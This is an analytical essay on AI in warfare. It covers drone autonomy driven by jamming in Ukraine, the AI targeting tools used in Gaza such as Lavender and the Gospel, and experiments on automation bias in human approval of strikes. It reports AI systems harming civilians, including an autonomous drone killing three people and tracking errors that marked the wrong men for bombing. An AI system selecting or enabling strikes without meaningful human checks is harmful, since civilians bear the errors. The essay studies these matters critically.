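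Russia has also tried to protect its drones' satellite navigation from jamming. In *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian expert expected Russian drones to carry 20-element anti-jam antennas that September. An antenna with many elements can suppress signals from the direction of a jammer while still receiving those from satellites. Russia's newer long-range weapons fly by satellite navigation instead of an operator's commands, so Ukraine has to jam the satellite signal to divert them. A better antenna counters that jamming without AI and does not change how targets are chosen.

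### Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control

Fibre-optic drones, which both sides adopted, offer the clearest test of the two explanations. A glass fibre unwinds from a spool as the drone flies, carrying video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. Radio jammers can't disrupt this link, and the pilot keeps a clear picture even when the drone drops behind a hill. But the drone has to carry the weight of the spool and can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and the pilot may lose control if the fibre snags or breaks.

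Both armies accepted those drawbacks for a link that let a person steer the drone all the way to impact. Fibre-optic drones make sense only if the main problem was the radio link rather than slow human reactions, because a cable does not make the pilot react faster.

At sea, where it had a dependable satellite link, Ukraine similarly kept human operators for its explosive boats. Kasapoglu argues that the link gave the boats a practical advantage, because operators could use their judgement as the situation changed. Ukraine could also send the boats into combat sooner than it could have developed and certified a fully autonomous version.

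Fibre-optic cables and satellite links can both get around jamming, but neither works everywhere. A fibre can't reach a refinery hundreds of kilometres away, and a satellite company can cut off access, as Russia found in February 2026. Armies therefore still want drones that can finish an attack on their own.

### Claims of fully autonomous attacks

Reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine need careful reading because the word "autonomous" has no fixed meaning there. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and its soldiers and manufacturers often call a drone autonomous when they mean only that nobody is on board or that it can do part of the job by itself.

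In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had attacked targets on a small scale without human involvement. The company said the software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. If the drone found and struck targets on its own, it was a fully autonomous weapon, but Saker gave no evidence that outsiders could check. Bondar, whose interviews covered the following year, found no such weapon in regular use.

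Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined Russia's V2U attack drone and said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The agency found a Jetson Orin on board, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. It thought the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which would help where jamming blocks satellite signals. The drone also had a modem for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to control it for at least part of the flight.

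The computer alone does not show that a drone chose its own targets. The German company Quantum Systems supplies Ukraine with a reconnaissance drone, the Vector, that uses the same model of Nvidia computer to process images. The company told CSIS that people make the final decisions. Investigators also need to know what software was running and whether anyone could intervene.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drone carried a camera but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. It was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting. The experts also examined unencrypted data on its computer, including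 terrain images and code that showed what kinds of target engineers had trained it to recognise.

According to these experts, an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software then picked the exact target by looking for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, without reaching the tanks. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

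*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other news reports gave the drone a stronger label than the evidence fully supports. A person had chosen the petrol station, so the software selected its target within a small area. That final selection is still enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The account also comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones, and the company confirmed the model, but the photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

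If the Ukrainian account is right, the attack is strong evidence of autonomy but poor evidence of a race to react faster. A petrol station doesn't move, so a slower attack would have found it just as easily. A drone without an antenna can't have its control link jammed, and it is also harder to detect because it sends no radio signals. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had warned three days earlier that AI-equipped Molniya drones might escape the usual detectors.

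Ukraine has run its own trials. Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that its forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. If so, autonomous drones had already killed people around the time that CSIS found no true autonomy on the battlefield. A small test doesn't contradict that finding, which was about what the forces had deployed.

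### Autonomy in late 2026

By late 2026 autonomous target selection was more than a sales claim, but it was still experimental. Meduza reported in August that the armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into use in Ukraine"), similarly found that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. Valle noted that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military.

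Ukrainian reports from the same months describe a gradual extension of terminal guidance. In August 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cited an analyst from the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, who described drones that could complete an attack after jamming cut their link. In September УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could help drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

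The Khartiia Brigade uses Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the brigade said that the software helps a drone pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack on a target someone has marked, or that it finds the target itself. Whether the Bumblebee is an autonomous weapon depends on which of these the brigade meant.

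### Groups of drones and interceptors

Jamming encourages autonomy in single drones, but Horowitz pointed out that it hinders groups of drones that need to communicate. By the end of 2024 Ukraine had carried out only small experiments with drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt as a group.

Some coordination software did reach combat. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had used a system from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People set the target area, and the drones worked out the route and when each would strike. The main benefit was that one crew could handle several drones, which reduces the number of pilots needed and may allow more targets to be attacked in the same time. This benefit doesn't depend on the drones acting faster than an enemy can react. The six or so Molniya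 drones over Zaporizhzhia also flew together, but none was transmitting, so they could not have coordinated by radio.

Interceptor drones are the case where reaction speed does matter. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to something on a screen, and in that time the Shahed moves more than 12 metres, several times its wingspan. The interceptor's pilot can allow for this if the Shahed flies straight, but less easily if it turns, and jet-powered drones leave even less time. Software that steers the interceptor over the last few hundred metres would help even with a perfect radio link.

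The decision to attack is usually less hurried. A Shahed may fly for hours before reaching its target, so a crew that detects it early has time to identify it and approve the interception. The need for fast reactions is a good reason to automate the end of the chase, but it does little to justify removing the person who starts it.

That changes when the warning time is only seconds. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it eventually hoped to build sentry drones for soldiers in trenches. They would scan the sky, take off by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached, and ram it or explode beside it. An attacker spotted 300 metres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour would arrive in about 11 seconds, which leaves a soldier little time to notice an alert, check it and approve a launch. The sentry drones would fit the second premise closely, but they were the last stage of a five-stage plan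 and were not in use.

People were still flying at least some interceptors in September 2026. A photograph in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) shows a Ukrainian soldier flying a P1-SUN interceptor by remote control, though one photograph is little evidence of how common this was. Even if interceptors become fully automatic, they will extend a practice that missile defence established decades before the war, and their targets will mostly be machines.

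### Whether the motive matters

A critic could accept all this and still think the reason for autonomy doesn't matter. McAuliffe fears that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting, and those incentives need not include a race for speed. Once a drone can recognise a tank, choose it and steer into it, its software doesn't restrict it to places with heavy jamming. A commander with a working radio link could launch a hundred such drones and skip the approvals because they take too long.

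Some manufacturers are already working towards this. ZIR System makes a module that detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. The company told CSIS it was aiming for full autonomy and that its system could already accept a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication. The company presents this as a way to cope with lost links, but the same function would let a force attack many targets at once, faster than its officers could review them.

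Autonomy designed to withstand jamming can leave people with less control than autonomy designed for speed. A crew can monitor a Patriot battery in automatic mode and shut it down, but no one can recall a Molniya drone that has no antenna. The human is out of the loop from launch, even though the attack is not especially fast.

The reason armies adopt autonomy still helps to predict what they will do next. If the reason is jamming, a better link can reduce the demand for autonomy, and the spread of fibre-optic drones shows that armies will use such links when they can. A better link would not relieve pressure for faster reactions, however. The reason also affects how dangerous the weapons are when they interact. A drone flying to a fixed target without a radio link can kill the wrong people, but it does not respond to enemy machines, so it cannot by itself start the chain of automatic reactions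 that a flash war requires. Interceptors and the drones they chase could come closer to starting one if each had software that responded to the other's moves.

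## AI-assisted target production in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took more than 250 hostages. Palestinian armed groups had no real air defences, so Israel's bombing did not depend on reacting faster than an enemy machine. The speed that mattered was how quickly the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) could find and attack targets. The IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, according to +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (2023). That is about 430 a day. Software helped find the targets, but people still ordered the strikes.

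Much of what is publicly known about the software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. The IDF rejects the outlets' central claims.

### Sariel's human bottleneck

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 war and after 10 days of the 2021 war. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an assessment by Noah Sylvia for the Royal United Services Institute, the IDF had created a directorate of several hundred people in 2019 to build up a "bank" of targets before the next war.

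Yossi Sariel thought a shortage of human attention limited how many targets an army could find and approve. He wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a sabbatical in the United States and published it under a pen name in 2021, the year he took command of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. The book calls this limit a "human bottleneck." Sariel argued that no number of analysts could produce enough targets each day in wartime. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a passage in which he imagined an army with 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of it. A person would still decide whether to attack.

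Allen and Husain had made a similar point about commanders. But software eases one of Sariel's two bottlenecks more than the other. It can search for thousands of targets at once, while a person still needs minutes or hours to approve each one. Vetting a recommendation in Gaza took between three minutes and five hours, according to a Washington Post investigation republished in the NZ Herald in December 2024. At 1,500 targets a day, three-minute reviews would take 75 hours of work, and five-hour reviews would take 7,500 hours, enough to occupy 625 analysts on 12-hour shifts. An army would therefore need either a great many reviewers or very short reviews to reach Sariel's numbers.

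### The four systems

Reports on the war name four main tools. One, the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. It uses hundreds of separate algorithms to search drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other surveillance data for patterns. Engineers trained one algorithm to spot a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The Gospel produces a location, such as a suspected tunnel, rocket launcher or militant's home. An analyst vets it, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, and a commander decides whether to strike.

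Lavender gives people a rating from 1 to 100, according to officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024). Officers supply data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software looks for the same characteristics in the rest of Gaza's population. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data include known members but no confirmed non-members, so the algorithm has to infer what separates the two. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses, which many civilians also do in a war. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target, and an analyst is supposed to check each case.

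Where's Daddy tracks the mobile phones of people whom the army has already marked and sends an alert when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. A targeting officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. One source told +972 Magazine that, on a day when attacks had slowed, he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative.

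An alert of this kind should shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, but it did not always shorten it enough. Officers sometimes failed to check again before the strike, and the bomb hit a house the target had already left.

Fire Factory helps plan strikes, and less public information is available about it. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) dates its first use in combat to 2021 and describes it as analysing large amounts of data to plan air strikes quickly. Staff use it to prepare attacks for a commander's approval. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say it combines two stages of targeting: developing the target and working out how to attack it. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott includes the choice of ammunition in the second stage.

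Elliott considers that combination dangerous because it weakens the separation between the people who decide what is a target and those who attack it. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to the article that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, July 2024) states that it is not known whether the IDF used machine learning at all to plan strikes in this war.

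### 37,000 names and 20 seconds

Before October 2023, Israeli officers used the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians nearby. Analysts built each case individually. After the Hamas attack, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it used an AI system, Lavender, to find them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

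A senior officer identified as B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. A separate check of the expected harm to civilians followed. At that pace, one person would need about 206 hours to approve 37,000 targets, and ten people could finish in less than a day. Three-minute reviews would take 1,850 hours. Five-hour reviews would take 185,000 hours, or more than seven weeks of 12-hour shifts for the 300 or so soldiers in the IDF's target centre.

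This calculation shows how much review time affects throughput, but not how many people the army approved as targets or attacked. The 37,000 were potential targets, and nobody has published the number of strikes that began with a Lavender rating.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the reported error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a manual check of several hundred of Lavender's selections, in which intelligence staff found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved wide use of the lists without further research into each person. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

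The true number of people wrongly listed could be higher. B. said that officers lowered the score threshold on days when they were short of targets, which let in weaker matches. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had found about 33,300 militants, yet Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad members could account for the difference, but Lavender would then have found the great majority of both groups' members. An error rate above 10 per cent at the peak seems at least as likely.

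Checking the target's sex could not catch most of Lavender's mistakes, because a man it had wrongly marked would pass the check. B. said that a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

The Post's investigation supports parts of this account. Two people told the newspaper that the army normally required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at certain times, the only confirmation needed was that the target was male. These sources were also anonymous, and some may be the same people who spoke to +972 Magazine.

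### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) says in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* that it is "completely false" that its systems choose strike targets autonomously or that it uses them in ways that break international law. It describes Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the procedure it describes, the analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Each strike also needs a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The IDF kept this position when it updated the document in October 2026.

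Some of Israel's earlier publicity is hard to reconcile with such a modest role. In November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a tool in a lecture for finding new militants by their similarity to known ones. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The lecturer did stress that people made the final decisions.

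According to Elliott, the IDF describes the purpose of the tools and the procedures that officers are supposed to follow, while the anonymous officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. This resolves much of the dispute, but the two sides still directly contradict each other on whether analysts independently examined each person Lavender marked. A written procedure can't show what the analysts actually did.

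Elliott used the IDF's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, to test whether careful review was possible. If about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, each had less than 17 minutes per target. But the number of lawyers is a guess, and Cox pointed out that not every target requires a lawyer's review. Many of the first targets also came from the existing bank, and a lawyer was supposed to have approved those before the war, although that approval could not establish who was in a building on the day of the strike.

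Sylvia's view changed as more reports appeared. *Israel's Targeting AI* argued that the Gospel probably only sorted intelligence while people created the targets, because commanders would not trust a system that did not explain its choices. By July 2024, Sylvia wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the large number of strikes suggested people were not thoroughly analysing each target.

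Outsiders can't check the rival accounts because the IDF has not let them examine the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. An investigator would need records showing what first suggested each target, who reviewed it and for how long, and whom the strike killed.

### What drove the tempo

The journal article *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron* relates each of the four tools to the OODA loop and says they "transformed the tempo and precision" of the campaign. The tempo certainly rose. The totals below come from +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation, and dividing each total by the length of its operation gives the daily rate.

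| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The 2021 operation suggests that software alone does not explain the increase in targets in 2023. The IDF already had the Gospel, Fire Factory and what was probably an early form of Lavender in 2021. An officer from Unit 8200 later said that data science had helped to hit 450 targets in that operation, or about 30 per cent of the total. Yet the army struck fewer targets per day than in 2008–09 or 2012, before it had any of these tools, and still ran short of targets. The systems may have improved by 2023, but Israel also needed more targets because it now aimed to destroy Hamas rather than carry out a limited operation.

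Israel's best-known figures on the software's output exaggerate the change. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. But Israel struck 3,400 targets in 2008–09, which would have taken 68 years to prepare at 50 a year, so its analysts must have been able to work faster than that. And 100 a day is less than a quarter of the rate at which Israel struck targets in autumn 2023. The Gospel may have produced many more by then, but the IDF has not published a daily figure for that war.

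Much of the initial surge came from target lists drawn up before the war. According to the Post, the IDF first attacked targets from a database it had compiled over years. When those ran low, it used the Gospel to generate hundreds more, which let the campaign continue without a break, according to two people familiar with the operation. The pace was already very high by then. The IDF reported 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 540 a day, and the announcement that Elliott cites implies an even higher rate. Nearly half of the 2,687 were what the army called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army bombed these mainly to pressure civilians, while the IDF said it was attacking Hamas assets inside them.

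The Israeli air force struck more than 3,500 sites between the end of a truce on 1 December and the middle of the month, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is at least 250 a day, well below the rate of the first week. The bombing was therefore fastest when the existing target lists were fullest, and new targets from the software mattered more for sustaining it than for its initial speed. However, the IDF had probably used the Gospel to help fill those lists since 2021, so the two sources of targets overlap.

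The army also loosened its limits on civilian harm. On 7 October it authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. It also removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger. In 2014, the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently acted lawfully.

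The targeting software and looser limits on civilian deaths reinforced each other. Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill, so a single order could open a whole group of targets to attack. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", one source said, officers could attack every target whose estimate was five or fewer. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not approve strikes by category.

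B. said that after the first week the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because families were often at home. The army later raised it again. This is one officer's memory, but it is the most direct evidence that the rules held back the number of strikes even when there were plenty of names on the list. Outside monitoring showed the effect on civilians. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) reports that Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its count for any comparable period anywhere in the world.

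The supply of bombs set another limit. The IDF said it dropped 6,000 in the first five days. Three officers told +972 Magazine that the army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs, to save the expensive guided ones. Another officer, identified as E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and the army stopped mainly to keep munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

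E.'s timing conflicts with the rest of the reporting. Other sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that officers added tens of thousands of names to the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, most of the names arrived when that kind of attack was already ending, and Lavender contributed less to the early tempo than one would expect from its 37,000 names.

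No public data show how much each factor contributed to the increase, and the factors were too interdependent for an exact breakdown to mean much. A strike needs a target, an approval and a bomb, and whichever is scarcest limits the pace. On the available evidence, the existing target bank and the looser rules explain most of the surge in the first two weeks. After that, the software probably mattered more, because the air force would otherwise have run short of targets, as it had in earlier wars. Commanders decided to hunt every low-ranking member of Hamas, but analysts working by hand could not have carried out that decision nearly as fast.

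### Old failures and new errors

Sylvia and Elliott conclude that AI amplified existing failures in Israeli targeting. Elliott calls the tools an "accelerant". In the 2024 RUSI article, Sylvia writes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, and blames indiscriminate strikes entirely on human choices. Sylvia's 2025 article adds that software reflects the attitudes of the army that builds and uses it, including how many civilian deaths that army considers acceptable.

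Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza supports this view, because Israel regularly bombed family homes then, before any of the four systems had been used in combat. According to +972 Magazine, 606 people died in such attacks that year, about a quarter of all civilian deaths in the operation. People also set the policies on power targets, unguided bombs and acceptable civilian deaths, and could have done so without an algorithm.

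But the software had its own faults. Tracking phones instead of people meant that a man could be killed because he had borrowed his brother's phone. An internal audit found that some of the tools for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Senior commanders could not tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, a former official told the Post. These errors would have been rarer, or at least easier to notice, when analysts researched a few dozen people one by one.

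### The humanitarian case

The IDF argues that better use of information makes strikes more accurate, and told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage". Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, argued that the faster Israel destroys an enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Sylvia is highly critical of the IDF but agrees that such software could in principle save lives. It could show planners how different bombs and locations would affect civilians, which could lead them to cancel a strike.

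Whether greater accuracy saves lives depends on how many more strikes the army carries out. Suppose the army strikes 100 targets that analysts chose by hand, and 20 of them are mistakes. If software halves the error rate but triples the number of targets, the army makes 30 mistaken strikes, so more people die by mistake even though each strike is more likely to be correct. The IDF has not published error rates from before and after it introduced the tools, so outsiders can't check its claim of greater accuracy.

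Misztal's prediction of a shorter war with fewer casualties did not come true in Gaza. By December 2024 the fighting had lasted 14 months, and Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 45,000 dead. The war might have lasted even longer without the software, but no comparable campaign exists to test that. The army did reduce the harm it permitted by changing its rules, which required no new technology. According to Reuters, from November 2023 it halved the number of civilians it was willing to endanger in an attack on a low-level target, though its rules remained far looser than before the war.

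## Decision-support speed and human approval

Decision-support speed is how much sooner a person can decide on an attack because software has done some of the finding, sorting or planning. A force can use it to shorten its kill-chain time or raise its target throughput. A person still approves each strike, unlike in an autonomous engagement. Israel's targeting systems in Gaza provided it, and so do Ukraine's Delta and the US military's Maven Smart System.

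Software has supported military decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a fixed formula. Newer systems look for patterns in large amounts of data. Some describe a situation, some predict what will happen, and some recommend an action. They are not weapons, though an army may well use them alongside autonomous weapons.

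When software speeds up targeting and planning, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a force needs 55 minutes to find a target and plan the strike, and 5 minutes to approve it. If software cuts the first part to 1 minute, approval rises from 8 per cent of the total time to 83 per cent. Approval is now the slowest step, and a commander who wants more speed can save little time anywhere else.

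### How approval could become a formality

Some critics argue that decision support can produce machine-speed war even when people approve every strike. They say recommendations arrive faster than staff can check them, so approval becomes routine. Eventually the people approving strikes stop catching mistakes, and the force makes decisions faster than anyone can correct them. Experts quoted in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* said that human oversight in the Iran war was becoming a rubber stamp.

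Some evidence points to very fast approvals. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, a senior US targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept". They also cite a study of Ukraine's armed forces that found only two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging it and warned that the human in the loop could become a "formality".

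Analysts may have checked a target carefully even if an officer approved it quickly. Forty-five seconds may be enough if they have already spent hours on the target and the officer is confirming their work, but it is far too little if the officer is the only person who looks at the evidence.

Software can produce more targets than a small staff could research. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run part of the Maven programme, said the United States could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. In exercises, one US Army corps ran its targeting with Maven and about 20 people. Twenty people each working 12 hours a day would have about 14 minutes of staff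 time per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than 3 minutes at 5,000, though a wartime staff might be much larger.

A backlog of unchecked recommendations becomes dangerous when commanders want to strike everything the software finds. Otherwise it does no harm, because they can leave those recommendations alone.

### Experiments on automation bias

Whether approval becomes routine depends partly on automation bias. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice. Most of the relevant experiments test errors of commission, and few involve soldiers.

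*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) presents what it calls the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

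In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that when the AI was wrong, the rate was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers more often after hearing that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than after hearing that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent).

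The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. But this figure is weak evidence of distrust, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, which seems to include people whose first answer already matched it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a different experiment. Volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteers said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

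When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Participants had unlimited time to think once the image reappeared, so people can defer to a machine even without time pressure.

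The two studies differ in whether people could check the advice. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's volunteers had only a faint memory, and those who changed their first answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it. An officer who can see a building's roof on a screen but not who is inside is closer to the volunteers' position than to the cadets'.

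*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler test in which participants looked at a group of people and picked out the terrorist. Nobody in the unaided group chose the person labelled C, but 35 per cent of those told that an AI had identified C did, making C the most common answer in that group. Several said they chose C because an advanced AI could not be wrong.

A more accurate system can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, 10 wrong strikes go ahead. If an upgrade cuts the errors to 20, but reviewers catch only 40 per cent because they see so few, 12 go ahead.

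Time pressure probably adds to the problem. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on how programmers rely on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust" and cites seven studies. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* applies the same reasoning to a plausible but hypothetical case in which an armed drone rapidly sends its supervising pilot a list of targets and the pilot overlooks the one that is a civilian aircraft.

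The experiments support a limited version of the critics' argument. People often follow bad advice when they cannot check it, but trained people with something to check it against usually resist. None of the studies tested experienced officers during hours of repetitive approvals, the situation the critics have in mind. Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and cadets answering a 12-minute survey were not under the stress of combat.

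There is even less evidence on whether human approval in real targeting cells is only a formality. A high approval rate would not settle the question, because officers should approve good recommendations. An army could test this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its officers catch.

People can also fail by overruling a machine that is right. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The researchers add that some failures blamed on automation bias are failures of policy. If an army's procedures tell officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. They think this fits the use of Lavender in Gaza better than the idea that operators had only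 seconds to decide.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these systems reply that faster analysis gives people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before his people had such software, they spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the remark and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

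By Cukor's percentages, an analyst on a ten-hour shift would spend 9 hours 42 minutes gathering data and 18 minutes thinking about it. If that is enough for one target, and software cuts the gathering to 42 minutes per target, the analyst could study the same target for more than nine hours or get through ten targets with 18 minutes of thought for each.

Whether a force uses the time saved by decision-support software to check targets or to strike more of them depends mostly on what limits the number of strikes. A force with few legitimate targets, few bombs or a narrow mission gains little from a longer target list, so it can spend the time on checking. In February 2024 the United States used Maven to help with more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, few enough for a staff to check carefully, and an official said that people had double-checked the recommendations.

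If commanders want as many strikes as possible, analysts will feel pressure to move on to the next target, as they did in Gaza. The officer who went from approving 30 targets an hour to 80 used the time he saved to approve more targets rather than to check each one further. He may still have learned as much about each target from one screen in 45 seconds as he once did from several in two minutes.

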